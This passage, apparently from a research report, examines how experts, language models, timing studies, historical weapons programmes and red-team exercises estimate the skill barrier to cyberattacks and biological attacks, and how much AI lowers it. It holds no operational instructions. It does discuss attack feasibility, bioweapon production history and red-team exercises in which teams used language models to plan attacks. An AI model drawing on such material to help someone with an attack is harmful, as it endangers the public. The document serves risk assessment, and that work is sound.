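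The experts then estimated the chance of success with an AI that could solve progressively harder problems from Cybench, a set of hacking-competition tasks. They put it at 30–35% with the models of the time and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks they were shown. Seven experts answered every question, and the organisers excluded two of them for misunderstanding what was asked. The experts had 15 minutes for each task, including discussion.

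For the easiest task, all seven final answers were between 25.5% and 30%. The experts may have judged that such a weak AI added almost nothing, or they may have stayed close to the baseline they were shown. One expert began at 75% and moved to 30% after the discussion. The others may have cleared up a misunderstanding, or the baseline may have influenced the expert to revise an outlying estimate. Showing half the panel a different baseline would have helped distinguish these explanations.

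Another expert used the baseline to infer the attackers' skills, reasoning that a group with a 25% chance of success could probably already do what the easiest task tested. This inference is sensible, but it means that an error in the baseline would affect the expert's view of the attackers as well as the starting number. Participants also asked how well defended the company was and how much time the group had, which the question did not specify.

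The experts worked in two groups, which drew different conclusions from the same material. The first group thought that many criminals have limited technical skills, so an AI that could solve difficult problems would help them a lot. The second thought that real attacks involve many messy, connected problems, so an AI that could solve isolated puzzles would add little. For the fourth of the five tasks, the first group's final answers were 55% to 60%, and the second group's was 33%. Even if both groups had fully accepted the 25% baseline, the first would have estimated that AI more than doubled it, and the second that AI raised it by about a third.

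### Simulated experts

Delphi studies take weeks of experts' time, so the SaferAI team also tried simulating the experts with language models. For their main study, Murray and colleagues prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 with descriptions of five experts, including a network defender, a threat-intelligence analyst and an AI security researcher. Each simulated expert received the baseline figures and a test problem, and estimated how much an AI that could solve the problem would help an attacker.

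In the ransomware scenario, where the modellers could compare the two panels, the simulated experts' probabilities were on average within 6% of the human experts' and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of counts and damages were often lower, by up to 70%. These differences multiply, so the human experts' estimate of the increase in total losses was in some cases more than ten times the simulated experts' estimate. The simulated experts also disagreed less with one another, perhaps because all five were the same model given different descriptions.

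The match on probabilities is weak evidence of accuracy. Both panels started from the same baseline, and when a step already has a 70% chance of success, they have little room to disagree about how much AI could raise it. The language model also learned from text that security specialists wrote, so it may share their mistakes. The human panel is an uncertain standard too, because nobody knows the true answers. Jackson and colleagues also worry about circularity, since the systems making the estimates are the same type as those whose risks are being estimated. They recommend checking simulated experts against outside data and combining them with human judgement.

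The simulated experts' answers also show how a difference in format can look like an effect of AI. In two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large firms, the models implied that the AI of late 2025 *reduced* the expected loss. The simulated experts did argue that unreliable tools could get in an attacker's way. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, which lowers the average even if the most likely value stays the same. The modellers calculate the average of a count as:

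average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If a baseline estimate ranges from 1 to 40 attackers, with 10 the most likely, the average is 13.5. If a simulated expert keeps 10 as the most likely number but narrows the range to 8 to 12, the average drops to 10. The expected number of attackers falls by about a quarter, even though no one has said that AI would deter any of them.

### Many small estimates or one total

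A GovAI survey on computer worms instead asked experts for the total directly. Worms are malicious programs, such as WannaCry and NotPetya, that copy themselves from one computer to another. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* combines case studies and a risk model with a pilot survey of cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters. It identifies developing unusually powerful attack tools as the main bottleneck.

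When respondents assumed that AI had made that capability widely available, their median probability of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Their median estimate of total yearly damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. The sample was small, and the report describes all the figures as highly uncertain. As with the epidemic forecasts, the increase in risk does not measure the skill barrier.

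Experts who are asked directly for the total can account for things a formula leaves out. If attacks become more profitable, more people will attempt them. As losses grow, victims will spend more on defence, governments may step in, and attackers will run out of easy targets. The SaferAI models multiply fixed numbers and include none of these effects. Breaking the question into parts can also hide disagreement. If experts agree on every part but not on the total, they must disagree with how the modellers combined the parts.

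SaferAI's modellers answer that their experts found narrow questions easier to think about. When a question is broad, experts may picture different attacks, and nobody can tell whether they disagree about the risk or about the question. Separate estimates also show which part of an attack contributes most to the risk, which helps defenders decide where to spend money. The modellers cite studies from 1988 to 1996 in which breaking questions up improved estimates, but they accept that these studies are old and may not apply to cyberattacks. They would like to compare the two approaches on the same scenario but have not yet done so.

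Jackson and colleagues partly support both sides. They favour keeping several models with different structures, because agreement among them would be informative even if each was crude. But they warn that extra detail can create a false sense of accuracy when data are poor, and that small changes in assumptions can greatly change the results. Increasing the number of quantities in a model from five to ten also raises the number of pairs that might be related from ten to 45. Most current models ignore these links, and estimating them would mean asking experts more questions.

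The reactions that the SaferAI models leave out matter more for yearly losses than for a pre-AI skill barrier, where the attacker and the defence are fixed. But small errors in the estimates for each step still multiply. An easy way to test the 6.4% figure would be to ask a separate group of practitioners how many of 100 attempts by the ten-person ransomware group would succeed, without showing them the figure or the nine steps.

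## Estimated and measured completion times

Completion times are easier to check than attack success rates, because researchers can time people on harmless tasks. Several groups have done this to measure AI. They label each task with the time a skilled person needs, then find the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time, which they call its time horizon. The labels record how long the work takes without AI. If someone also estimated the time for the same task, comparing the estimate with the label shows how accurate it was.

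METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced the method in March 2025. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, fitted this curve to each AI system's results:

P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is a task's label, h is the AI's time horizon, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%. The formula depends only on the ratio of h to t, so if every label were half the true time, every horizon would also be half its true value.

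### Timing professionals

METR timed software engineers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists, who had about five years of relevant experience on average. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), recruits must pass a test task and have either a degree from a top-100 university or more than three years of relevant work. METR recorded their screens and threw out attempts that used forbidden AI tools, so most of the times are a fair pre-AI baseline for a professional. The exceptions are seven machine-learning research tasks on which people could use AI.

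METR had timings for 148 of the 169 tasks. Its researchers estimated times for the other 21 from informal trial runs and the times for similar tasks.

Most of the measured labels are the geometric mean of the completion times of successful attempts. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out failures makes tasks look shorter than they are, and on the longer sets of tasks only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. For example, ten people might try a task, with five finishing after 1, 1.5, 2, 3 and 4 hours and the other five giving up after eight hours. The label would be about two hours, although seven of the ten were still working at that point. The group would have worked 51.5 hours in total, or about ten hours per success. The bias is worst for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded.

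METR left failures out because its pay scheme encouraged people to abandon difficult tasks for ones where they could earn more, and because some of those who failed lacked the right expertise. When Kwa and colleagues applied the time-horizon method to the people themselves, the result was only about 1.5 hours, even though METR paid people for up to eight hours per task.

A label therefore captures only part of a pre-AI skill barrier, because it gives the time that successful people needed but not the share of people who succeed. In SaferAI's ransomware model, which has rough inputs, a successful attempt takes ten person-days. But counting failed attempts, the group spends about 78 person-days for every success, at five person-days per attempt and a 6.4% success rate.

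The labels are also noisy. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report roughly four timed attempts per task in METR's later set of 228 tasks. If two-thirds of people finish within a factor of two of the typical time, an estimate of that time from four successful attempts can still be off by about a factor of two in either direction. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 recordings and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This may help explain why Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes.

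Measured times are scarcest for long tasks. In the 228-task set, 29% of the labels are expert estimates, compared with 12% in the original set. METR labeled 31 tasks as taking eight hours or more but had measured times for only five of them. People spent 2,529 hours on the original set alone, and a single task lasting several months would take hundreds more. Many harmful tasks are that long, so most of the measured times are for much shorter work.

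### Estimates and times for the same tasks

METR also compared other people's estimates with measured times, using SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software faults that AI systems try to fix. Contractors had sorted the faults into four bands by how long they estimated an engineer would need to fix them. Kwa and colleagues converted each band into a single time and timed people fixing six of the faults.

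| Contractors' band | Number METR used | Average measured time | Tasks timed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 3.9 minutes | 32.9 minutes | 4 |
| 1 to 4 hours | 120 minutes | 131.6 minutes | 2 |

Measured times were about 10% above the estimate for the longer tasks and more than eight times the estimate for the short ones. Part of the gap for the short tasks comes from METR's conversion. The contractors had said only "under 15 minutes", which METR converted to 3.9 minutes, the geometric mean of 1 and 15. Still, the four attempts took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes, so three of them went over 15 minutes.

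The contractors may have been right, because they were estimating for an engineer who had already spent a few hours getting to know the software, while METR timed people who had not. In another experiment, METR gave outsiders faults from its own software to fix. The staff who maintained it needed 5 to 20 minutes for each of four fixes, while the outsiders took 69 to 113 minutes, or roughly 5 to 18 times as long. Unfamiliarity with the software could therefore explain the whole eightfold error.

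Whatever the cause, the short labels made older models, which could do only the easy tasks, look weaker than they were, and so made AI progress look faster. Among models from 2024, the time horizon doubled about every 70 days with the SWE-bench labels and every 143 days with METR's own tasks.

### The fastest team in a competition

In capture-the-flag competitions, teams race to solve security puzzles, and the time the first team takes to solve each one is often public. Researchers like these first-solve times because they are free and come from real attempts, but they reflect the fastest team rather than a typical expert. Suppose the median team needs four hours to solve a puzzle and two-thirds of teams take between two and eight. The fastest of 100 teams would typically need about 40 minutes, and the fastest of 1,000 about 25. A difficulty label based on first-solve time therefore depends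 on how many teams enter.

Full competition results let researchers choose a more typical reference point. In Cyber Apocalypse, a March 2025 competition, 3,994 human teams solved at least one puzzle. Using these results, *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) found that AI could solve puzzles that take a median participant about an hour.

An early study of AI hacking skills used first-solve times and AI-assisted estimates. In *ai task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) found that the best models had a time horizon of six minutes. After a reader objected that first-solve times come from the fastest team, Peters agreed that this could be a significant reason the result was so much lower than METR's for software.

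### Professionals' estimates in cybersecurity

Peters later co-founded Lyptus Research, which brought in professionals. Peters's *extending cyber task horizons* (2025) describes a plan to pay a security expert for estimates and reconcile them with first-solve times where those existed. The finished study had 291 tasks, and ten offensive-security professionals helped calibrate the times. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, quotes its main result, that the best models tested succeeded half the time on tasks that take experts 3.1 to 3.2 hours.

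The rise from six minutes to three hours took about eight months. At the five-month doubling time Peters originally found, six minutes would have grown to only about 18. Better AI may explain much of the difference, but the tasks and labels also changed, so the two figures aren't directly comparable. Test conditions also affect the measured horizon. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that one model's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when Lyptus let it process five times as much text, with no change in how long people took.

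*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also mixes timings and estimates. AISI timed experts on over a third of its tasks and used expert estimates for the rest, which it says could be too high or too low. It also warns that other experts might be faster or slower than the ones it timed. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, the longest takes 12 hours, and AISI has few timings for any of the six. Claude Mythos Preview, a recent model, completed all six every time, so AISI needs longer tasks to measure such models, and longer tasks are the hardest to time.

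### Language models as estimators

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, asked two language models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, how long people would take on Cybench, the hacking-competition tasks that SaferAI showed its pilot panel. The models put the tasks in roughly the right order but consistently gave times longer than the recorded first-solve times. Those estimates could still be right, since an ordinary expert should take longer than the fastest team. On SWE-bench, the models' estimates were too close together to separate the longer time bands well.

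Liu and colleagues prefer to infer human times from which tasks AI models fail. On Cybench, after they excluded tasks that no model had solved, 92% of their estimates were within a factor of two of the first-solve time. The method is risky for estimating a pre-AI barrier because it assumes that tasks that are hard for AI are also hard for people. If a task takes people weeks but is easy for AI, the method would greatly underestimate the human time, and AI helps most with tasks of this kind.

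Language models may also be poor at distinguishing levels of skill. In *AgentTime* (2026), replacing "a skilled human professional" with "a human expert" changed two models' time estimates by only about 3%. The two phrases are close in meaning, but differences in skill can change how long a task takes several-fold.

### Beginners, intermediates and experts

For *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, Schachner and Wachter (2026) surveyed 29 people who had tried puzzles from the Austria Cybersecurity Challenge. Respondents rated their own skill and reported how long each puzzle had taken them. The table shows the average times in hours.

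| Puzzle | Beginners | Intermediates | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorpoFeed | 3.0 | 1.69 | 0.62 |
| Nokia | 5.12 | 1.67 | 1.0 |
| Cyber-Gateway | no data | 0.95 | 0.1 |
| KDF_Dream | no data | 4.0 | 1.0 |

On CorpoFeed, beginners took almost five times as long as experts. The times understate the difference, because only two of the four beginners solved the puzzle, while all 14 more experienced people did. A label of 0.62 hours would be about right for experts but far too low for beginners.

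The exact ratios aren't reliable. Only three experts tried CorpoFeed, and each of the other expert figures comes from one person. Survey respondents reported their times from memory and may not be typical competitors. About half said they used AI for individual tasks such as coding, so some of these times may include AI help. Controlled trials can time less skilled people under supervision, as RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* did with 157 participants.

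### Developers' judgement of their own speed

In July 2025, METR published a trial that tested how well practitioners judge AI's effect on their own work. Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers estimated AI's effect before and after doing the tasks, and economists and machine-learning researchers also forecast it.

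| | Change in completion time with AI |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% shorter |
| Machine-learning researchers' forecast | 38% shorter |
| Developers' forecast | 24% shorter |
| Measured result | 19% longer |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% shorter |

For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the developers expected to need 76 minutes with it. They took 119, yet their estimate after doing the tasks still implied about 80. With only 16 developers, the size of the slowdown is uncertain, but all the forecasts wrongly predicted a speedup. The developers' forecast was the closest, so knowing the work may have helped a little.

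The developers misjudged the difference that AI made, whereas the planning fallacy can make people too optimistic about a job whatever tools they use. Their mistake therefore gives more reason to doubt experts' estimates of uplift, such as those from SaferAI's panels, than to doubt experts' estimates of how long work takes without AI. The developers were also working on software they already knew, and people doing that may gain less from AI than novices do.

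METR measured the slowdown with the AI tools of early 2025 and has found it hard to update the result. It ran a larger follow-on with 57 developers in late 2025, but according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, METR reported that developers were selective about which tasks they submitted and that their time reports were unreliable. If developers hold back tasks they don't want to do without AI, the trial loses the tasks on which AI helps most and underestimates how useful AI is. The same reluctance will make pre-AI baselines harder to measure as more practitioners come to depend on AI.

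### Turning hours into money

Most studies calculate a task's cost by multiplying the hours it takes by an hourly wage, rather than asking experts for the cost. Kwa and colleagues use $143.61 an hour, the average salary of a Google engineer at level L4 divided by 2,000 working hours. At that rate, a task that takes an expert 3.2 hours costs about $460.

Any error in the label carries over into this calculation. In the earlier example of ten people attempting a task, the two-hour label implies a cost of about $290, but the group spent about ten hours per success, which would cost about $1,480.

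A wage may also misstate what an attacker's time costs, because an employer pays for office space and management on top of the salary, while an amateur working in the evenings pays nobody. RAND's OC4 tier has 100 people working for a year on a budget of up to $10 million. At METR's rate, their labour alone would cost about $29 million, so the budget must be based on much cheaper labour or exclude most of it. Multiplying hours by a wage also omits equipment and infrastructure, which may be what a skilled person with little money lacks.

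For *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), ten offensive-security experts at Google estimated the time and money needed to repeat notable past attacks. They assumed that a median-skilled security expert at Google would do the work without AI. For each phase of an attack, they gave ranges for person-days and for direct expenses such as hardware. They could then reconsider their answers after seeing a colleague's estimates or comments.

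These answers specify the person and the tools, and they list labour separately from other spending, so a reader can substitute a different wage. Adjusting them for a less skilled attacker is harder, because that person might need several times as many days, as the beginners did on CorpoFeed, or might never finish.

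## Past attempts and red-team exercises

Some harmful tasks take far too long to time in a study, but people have attempted them, and researchers know roughly how long they spent and what they achieved. These cases provide a check on experts' estimates. Biological weapons programmes are among the best documented. The figures below come from the 2014 book *Barriers to Bioweapons* by Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University.

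| Programme | Years | Spending | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 60 | about $35 billion | Several working weapons, but work on engineered germs stayed exploratory |
| United States | 27 | about $700 million | A small arsenal |
| Iraq | 20 | over $80 million in the last five years | Ineffective bombs |
| South Africa | 12 | over $30 million | Only poisons for assassination |
| Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult | 6 | about $10 million | Failed at every stage |

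The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people, according to *U.S. Germ Warfare Research Pushes Treaty Limits* (Miller, Engelberg and Broad, 2001), while Iraq's had about a hundred. Aum had more money than almost any lone attacker could raise. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) attributes Aum's failure to a poor understanding of the bacterium it was using.

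One failure is only weak evidence against a high estimate, just as a decade without an attack was only weak evidence against the Lugar survey's estimates. Even five failures in a row would not rule out a high success rate, because a group with a 45% chance of success on each attempt would still fail all five about 5% of the time. The programmes in the table also had different goals. The states wanted arsenals, so their spending is a poor guide to the minimum cost of a smaller task.

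Counts of attacks cover more cases, but they can't give a success rate because they leave out people who tried and gave up. Mouton and colleagues cite a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, of which 36 used a biological weapon. That is about 0.02%, although their report prints 0.0001%. The average death toll they give implies that the 36 attacks killed nine people in total. These figures show that terrorists rarely use biological weapons and have done little damage with them. Terrorists may also avoid these weapons because they have easier ways to kill people, whatever their chances of making one.

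### What the record leaves out

Secret programmes usually become known through defections, arrests or inspections. Miller and colleagues report that American intelligence got a full picture of the Soviet and Iraqi programmes only in the 1990s, after several officials had defected. A successful mass attack would be hard to hide, so any successes missing from the record are probably groups that acquired the ability to carry one out but never used it. Such groups still matter when estimating how hard an attack is, because they had the skill to carry one out.

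Most people who could complete a harmful task never try, so they don't appear in the record of past attempts. If a thousand people in 1990 had the necessary skill but no wish to hurt anyone, the record would look the same as if nobody had the skill. The record also omits people who looked into the idea for a week and dropped it. Leaving out capable people who never tried makes the tasks look harder than they were, while leaving out early failures makes them look easier, and nobody knows which omission is larger.

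The cases are also old. Aum's programme ended in 1995, when it had almost none of the online information available in 2021, the year OpenAI chose for its baseline. Aum's failure is better evidence about 2021 if the group lacked skills that people still have to learn at the bench than if it lacked information, which has since become much easier to find. Analysts may be too confident about which it lacked, because hindsight bias makes a known failure look inevitable.

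### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Ouagrham-Gormley thinks a lack of skills was the main obstacle and still is. In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, she argues that a new team has to adapt written instructions to its own equipment and surroundings, and that no single person has all the experience this takes. She adds that some of this experience is lost when a team breaks up, and that a group hiding from the police will find it harder to build up because secrecy makes it harder for members to learn from one another.

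Her main example is a Soviet plant in Kazakhstan that took five years to produce a weapon designed in Russia, even though it had received detailed instructions and samples. The staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when some of the designers came to work with them, and adapting the process to the site took another three years of experiments.

The delay is better evidence than an opinion about difficulty, because it happened to trained people with state support. But there was no second plant for comparison, so it's hard to say how much of the delay came from missing know-how rather than the ordinary trouble of starting up a factory. Much of her book rests on interviews from 2008 to 2012 with former weapons scientists, who knew the work first-hand but were recalling it many years later. Specialists also have some motive to describe their own work as hard.

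Revill and Jefferson (2014), in *Tacit knowledge and the biological weapons regime*, take a milder position. They argue that ignoring tacit knowledge distorts assessments of the threat, but accept that information and communication technology has partly eroded the barrier. A related paper, *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, challenges what it calls "myths" about how accessible biology has become. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* found that policy analysts hardly mentioned tacit knowledge. One exception described synthetic biology, which tries to make living things easier to engineer, as an "assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge". That phrase describes the field's aim and isn't evidence that the field has achieved it.

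Scientists at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio think the tacit knowledge barrier is overrated. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026), Jia, Chandler Bostock, Mak and four colleagues argued that the term “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills of very different difficulty. Some take days or weeks to learn, while others, such as working out why an experiment has failed in a way nobody has described, take years. The security risk depends on which of these skills a dangerous outcome requires, and Jia and colleagues believe that the simplest kind of misuse needs only the basic ones.

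Their evidence is mostly their combined experience of about 60 years in the laboratory and the large number of people with basic training. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and related subjects in 2022, and 7,500 students a year enter iGEM, a competition to engineer living things. These figures show that basic skills are common, but most of those people learned with teachers and equipment. The figures don't show how many untrained people would succeed alone, or whether basic skills are enough for a harmful task. One would also expect experienced scientists to suffer from the curse of knowledge. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* also mentions iGEM, as a symbol of the supposed trend towards easy access, which it disputes.

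Much of this disagreement arises because the experts are assessing different tasks. Ouagrham-Gormley considers a complete weapon, which takes several kinds of expertise over many stages, and she criticises assessments that cover only the first stage. SecureBio's scientists are discussing laboratory work, which is also what Righetti's 1% and 20% cover. A panel member could agree with Ouagrham-Gormley about weapons and, without contradiction, give a high estimate for the laboratory work alone.

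SecureBio and Ouagrham-Gormley disagree about what persistence can achieve. If a beginner has a 20% chance of getting a step right on each try, and the tries are independent, five tries give a 67% chance of at least one success. That would support SecureBio's view. But a beginner who can't tell what went wrong may repeat the same mistake, which would keep the chance close to 20% and support Ouagrham-Gormley's view. Historical cases and degree statistics can't show which is more realistic, because that requires watching beginners work. Even then, the cause of a failure can be unclear. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that language models often gave wrong advice to the novices in one laboratory trial, so missing tacit knowledge wasn't the only thing holding them back.

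### The Nth Country Experiment

A red-team exercise avoids some of the gaps in the historical record, because the organisers know who took part and see the failures as well as the successes. In the 1960s, US officials worried about which countries would next acquire nuclear weapons, and the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, ran a red-team exercise to learn whether a few capable physicists could design one from public sources. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) dates the work from May 1964 to April 1967.

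The laboratory chose two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, and a third joined in 1965 before one of the original pair left. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified US documents, they spent about three person-years on the design. The laboratory had planned for one year only because the physicists' appointments lasted that long, so the overrun doesn't show that anyone misjudged the difficulty. The cost of the exercise doesn't seem to be public. The participants had free use of the laboratory's computers.

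The supervising committee took unusual care to keep existing weapons knowledge from reaching the physicists. They could communicate with the committee only in writing, because an experienced designer's facial expression could have revealed that they were on the wrong track. They also had to avoid classified information, although they worked inside a weapons laboratory.

The exercise ended with a "hypothetical test", in which experienced weapons designers judged the design on paper without anyone building the device. One of them, James Frank, later told the physicists that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", comparable to Hiroshima. The judges' own designs had been tested, an advantage that few panels on misuse have. Their verdict was still an expert opinion, and the reasons for it remain secret. The US government has released the main report but blacked out most of the design,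 the list of sources and the conclusions about whether the design was practical. The Archive has appealed against some of the deletions in a second report.

One success in one attempt is compatible with any success rate from about 5% upwards. The team was also unusual. When someone asked at a briefing whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, saying these three were in the top quarter of American physicists with doctorates. Unlike the scientists who designed the first bombs, they also knew from the start that a bomb could be built.

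The exercise may have overstated the difficulty of designing a weapon. The physicists chose the harder of two kinds of design, partly because it was a more interesting problem. Two reviewers remarked that this was natural for scientists, but that a government might care more about quick results. The exercise also left out most of the difficulty of getting a weapon, since the physicists never had to make anything, and Frank thought that passing on knowledge and understanding was much harder than passing on blueprints. The report estimated that facilities to produce the nuclear material would cost $60 million, plus about $10 million a year to run, so three physicists' salaries would have been a trivial part of a small country's total cost.

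### Project Bacchus

The US Defense Threat Reduction Agency went further in 1999 and 2000 by having people do some of the physical work. In Project Bacchus, a small team built a laboratory in the Nevada desert from commercially available equipment and grew harmless bacteria in place of dangerous ones. *Secret Nevada lab used off-the-shelf products to create anthrax* (Lowy, 2001) reports that the team consisted of microbiologists and engineers with experience common in the drug or pesticide industry. None were specialists in biological weapons. The project cost about $1.6 million, and the team was producing significant quantities of bacteria within weeks.

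Officials gave different accounts of what the exercise was for. In the U.S. Department of Defense's *News Briefing* (2001), a spokeswoman said its purpose was to find signatures, the traces that might allow investigators to detect such a laboratory. Pentagon officials told Miller and colleagues that it had demonstrated how easily a terrorist or hostile state could build one. The Arms Control Association's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted* mentions both aims. The difference matters because an exercise meant to find signatures needs a working laboratory to observe, so its organisers have good reason to hire people who will succeed.

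According to Lowy, the sensors found no significant signature. Jay Davis, the agency's former head, who had overseen the project, said a terrorist could have used a similar facility to make enough of a real agent to kill thousands of people. But the team did not turn its product into a weapon, which Davis said was to avoid violating the treaty that bans such weapons. It also did not try to spread the product, a step Davis called a key hurdle. His estimate of thousands of deaths is therefore an extrapolation from the part the team completed. Some of the project was still classified when Lowy wrote.

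Bacchus cost less than a sixth of what Aum spent and got further with the part it attempted. This fits the view that trained people were the scarce resource, since Aum had the money but lacked the understanding. However, the Bacchus team also worked with harmless material and had no reason to fear arrest, so the exercise can't show how much of the gap came from skill and how much from working legally. It also can't show how people without industrial experience would have fared, because the agency didn't recruit any.

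### RAND's planning exercise

Unlike the older exercises, the one that Mouton and colleagues ran at RAND in the summer of 2023 had a comparison group. Twelve teams of three researchers played malicious groups planning a biological attack. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, and two teams also had one of two language models, which RAND calls A and B. RAND assigned teams to scenarios and tools at random. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, with at most 80 hours of work per person. Nobody did laboratory work.

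Eight judges then scored the plans. Four were experts in biology and four in security, and they included two RAND researchers, a retired senior officer and two people from biotechnology investment. They rated each plan from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless), with the biologists judging its science and the others its practicality. RAND combined the two ratings with a geometric mean:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

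The viability score penalises a plan that rates high on practicality but very low on biology, or the reverse. Ratings of 5 and 1 give a viability of 2.2, while two ratings of 3 give 3. One team with model A scored 4.5 on practicality and 1.25 on biology, for a viability of 2.37.

| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and model A | Internet and model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
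| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Teams with a model scored 0.22 points lower on average than teams without one. If the models had made no difference, a gap at least that large would have arisen by chance about 64% of the time. The judges rated none of the plans as satisfactory, which required a score of 7. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of the time could not help with planning such an attack.

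The sample was too small to support a much stronger conclusion. Mouton and colleagues say that it could have detected a difference of about one point, and that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take ten times as many teams. By the usual rule that halving the detectable difference requires four times the sample, it would take about 20 times as many. A single team could also shift the result. The internet-only team in the fourth scenario spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise and scored lowest of the four control teams. Without that scenario, the gap between teams with and without a model would have been 0.56 points instead of 0.22.

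The models' safeguards also make the result harder to interpret. Model A refused to answer many detailed questions, so its users fell back on the internet, and RAND tested the models only with their safeguards in place. The exercise is now mainly of historical interest as evidence about AI, but its internet-only scores are still a rare attempt at a baseline for planning.

### From a rating to a success rate

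An average score of 3.52 out of 9 falls between "significant flaws" and "multiple flaws", and it can't be converted into a probability of success. If plans rated 3 had a 0.1% chance of success and plans rated 4 had a 1% chance, a model that raised scores from 3 to 4 would make success ten times as likely. If the chances were 1% and 1.2%, the same increase in score would make success only a fifth more likely. The scale is also inconsistent, because a plan rated 6 needs "minimal adjustment", while a plan rated 7, which is supposed to be better, needs "moderate adaptation".

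The exercise still depended on structured expert elicitation, in this case a Delphi method. The judges scored the plans privately and then met for two days. For each plan, the judge who gave the lowest score explained it, then the judge who gave the highest did the same, and everyone scored again. RAND reports that scores fell by more than half a point on average, over twice the difference between teams with and without a model. The drop shows how much a baseline score can depend on the judging procedure, though a general drop doesn't bias the comparison between the two groups because it affects both.

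Nobody could check the judges' accuracy. None of the plans will be carried out, and RAND doesn't describe giving the judges seed questions, such as old plans with known outcomes. If all eight judges tended to mark plans down for flaws that a determined group could have fixed, the scores would be too low, and discussion among the judges wouldn't reveal it. Righetti's risk model has the same problem, because it defines one of its AI thresholds by whether a similar panel would call the resulting plans satisfactory.

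### What exercises add to panels

A team that has to do the work runs into obstacles that the organisers of an expert panel didn't think to ask about. Several of RAND's teams found that they had to check what the language model told them, and one thought that this might cancel out the benefit. Someone estimating how much a model helps could easily consider the quality of its answers and forget the hours spent verifying them. Other teams settled for less ambitious goals than their scenario suggested because they doubted that they could achieve more. Panel discussions can also reveal obstacles, but only if someone on the panel already knows about them. SaferAI's experts, for example, pointed out that newcomers to ransomware need established criminals to accept them.

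Red-team exercises take a lot of time. RAND's 12 main teams could have worked up to 2,880 hours in total, not counting the judges' time, to produce 12 plans. Righetti's 11 reviewers spent perhaps 55 hours in total and estimated every part of the risk model, including parts that no exercise could safely act out. Expert panels can also consider many kinds of attacker, while each exercise covers only the few that its organisers have time to stage.

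RAND's organisers also had to choose between realism and comparability. They argue against standardising exercises too strictly, because attackers are inventive and a fixed script would test only the dangers its writers had foreseen. But they found that differences between teams probably affected the scores more than access to a language model did, and they recommend giving future teams more uniform skills and guidance. More uniform teams would make the comparison more precise but applicable to a narrower range of attackers.

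Three extra teams in the third scenario show how much scores depend on who is recruited. Two had relevant operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and they scored 2.12 and 1.25. The third, whose members were very experienced with language models but had no background in biology or operations, scored 5.24, the highest of all 15 teams. Mouton and colleagues attribute its success mainly to diligent reading of published research, which the internet-only teams could have done too. Its score also came from only four judges, who didn't go through the group discussion that lowered the other scores.

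The two low-scoring teams are the closest any of these exercises came to testing novices. Both had a language model, and RAND ran no similar team without one for comparison.

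## Controlled trials with and without AI

A controlled uplift trial randomly assigns which participants may use AI, providing the comparison that RAND's two low-scoring teams lacked. If participants could choose, the most motivated might all pick AI, and researchers couldn't tell how much of their performance came from the AI. Random assignment tends to spread ability and motivation evenly across the two groups. Any difference in their results then comes from AI access or chance, and a statistical test estimates how large a difference chance alone could plausibly produce.

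The control arm of a trial tells us more about how hard a task was before AI than the difference between the arms does, because it measures the baseline that expert panels have to guess. If 5 of 76 novices complete a set of tasks without AI, that is an observed result, although the tasks are proxies for harmful ones and the rate holds only under the trial's conditions.

### Grading written answers

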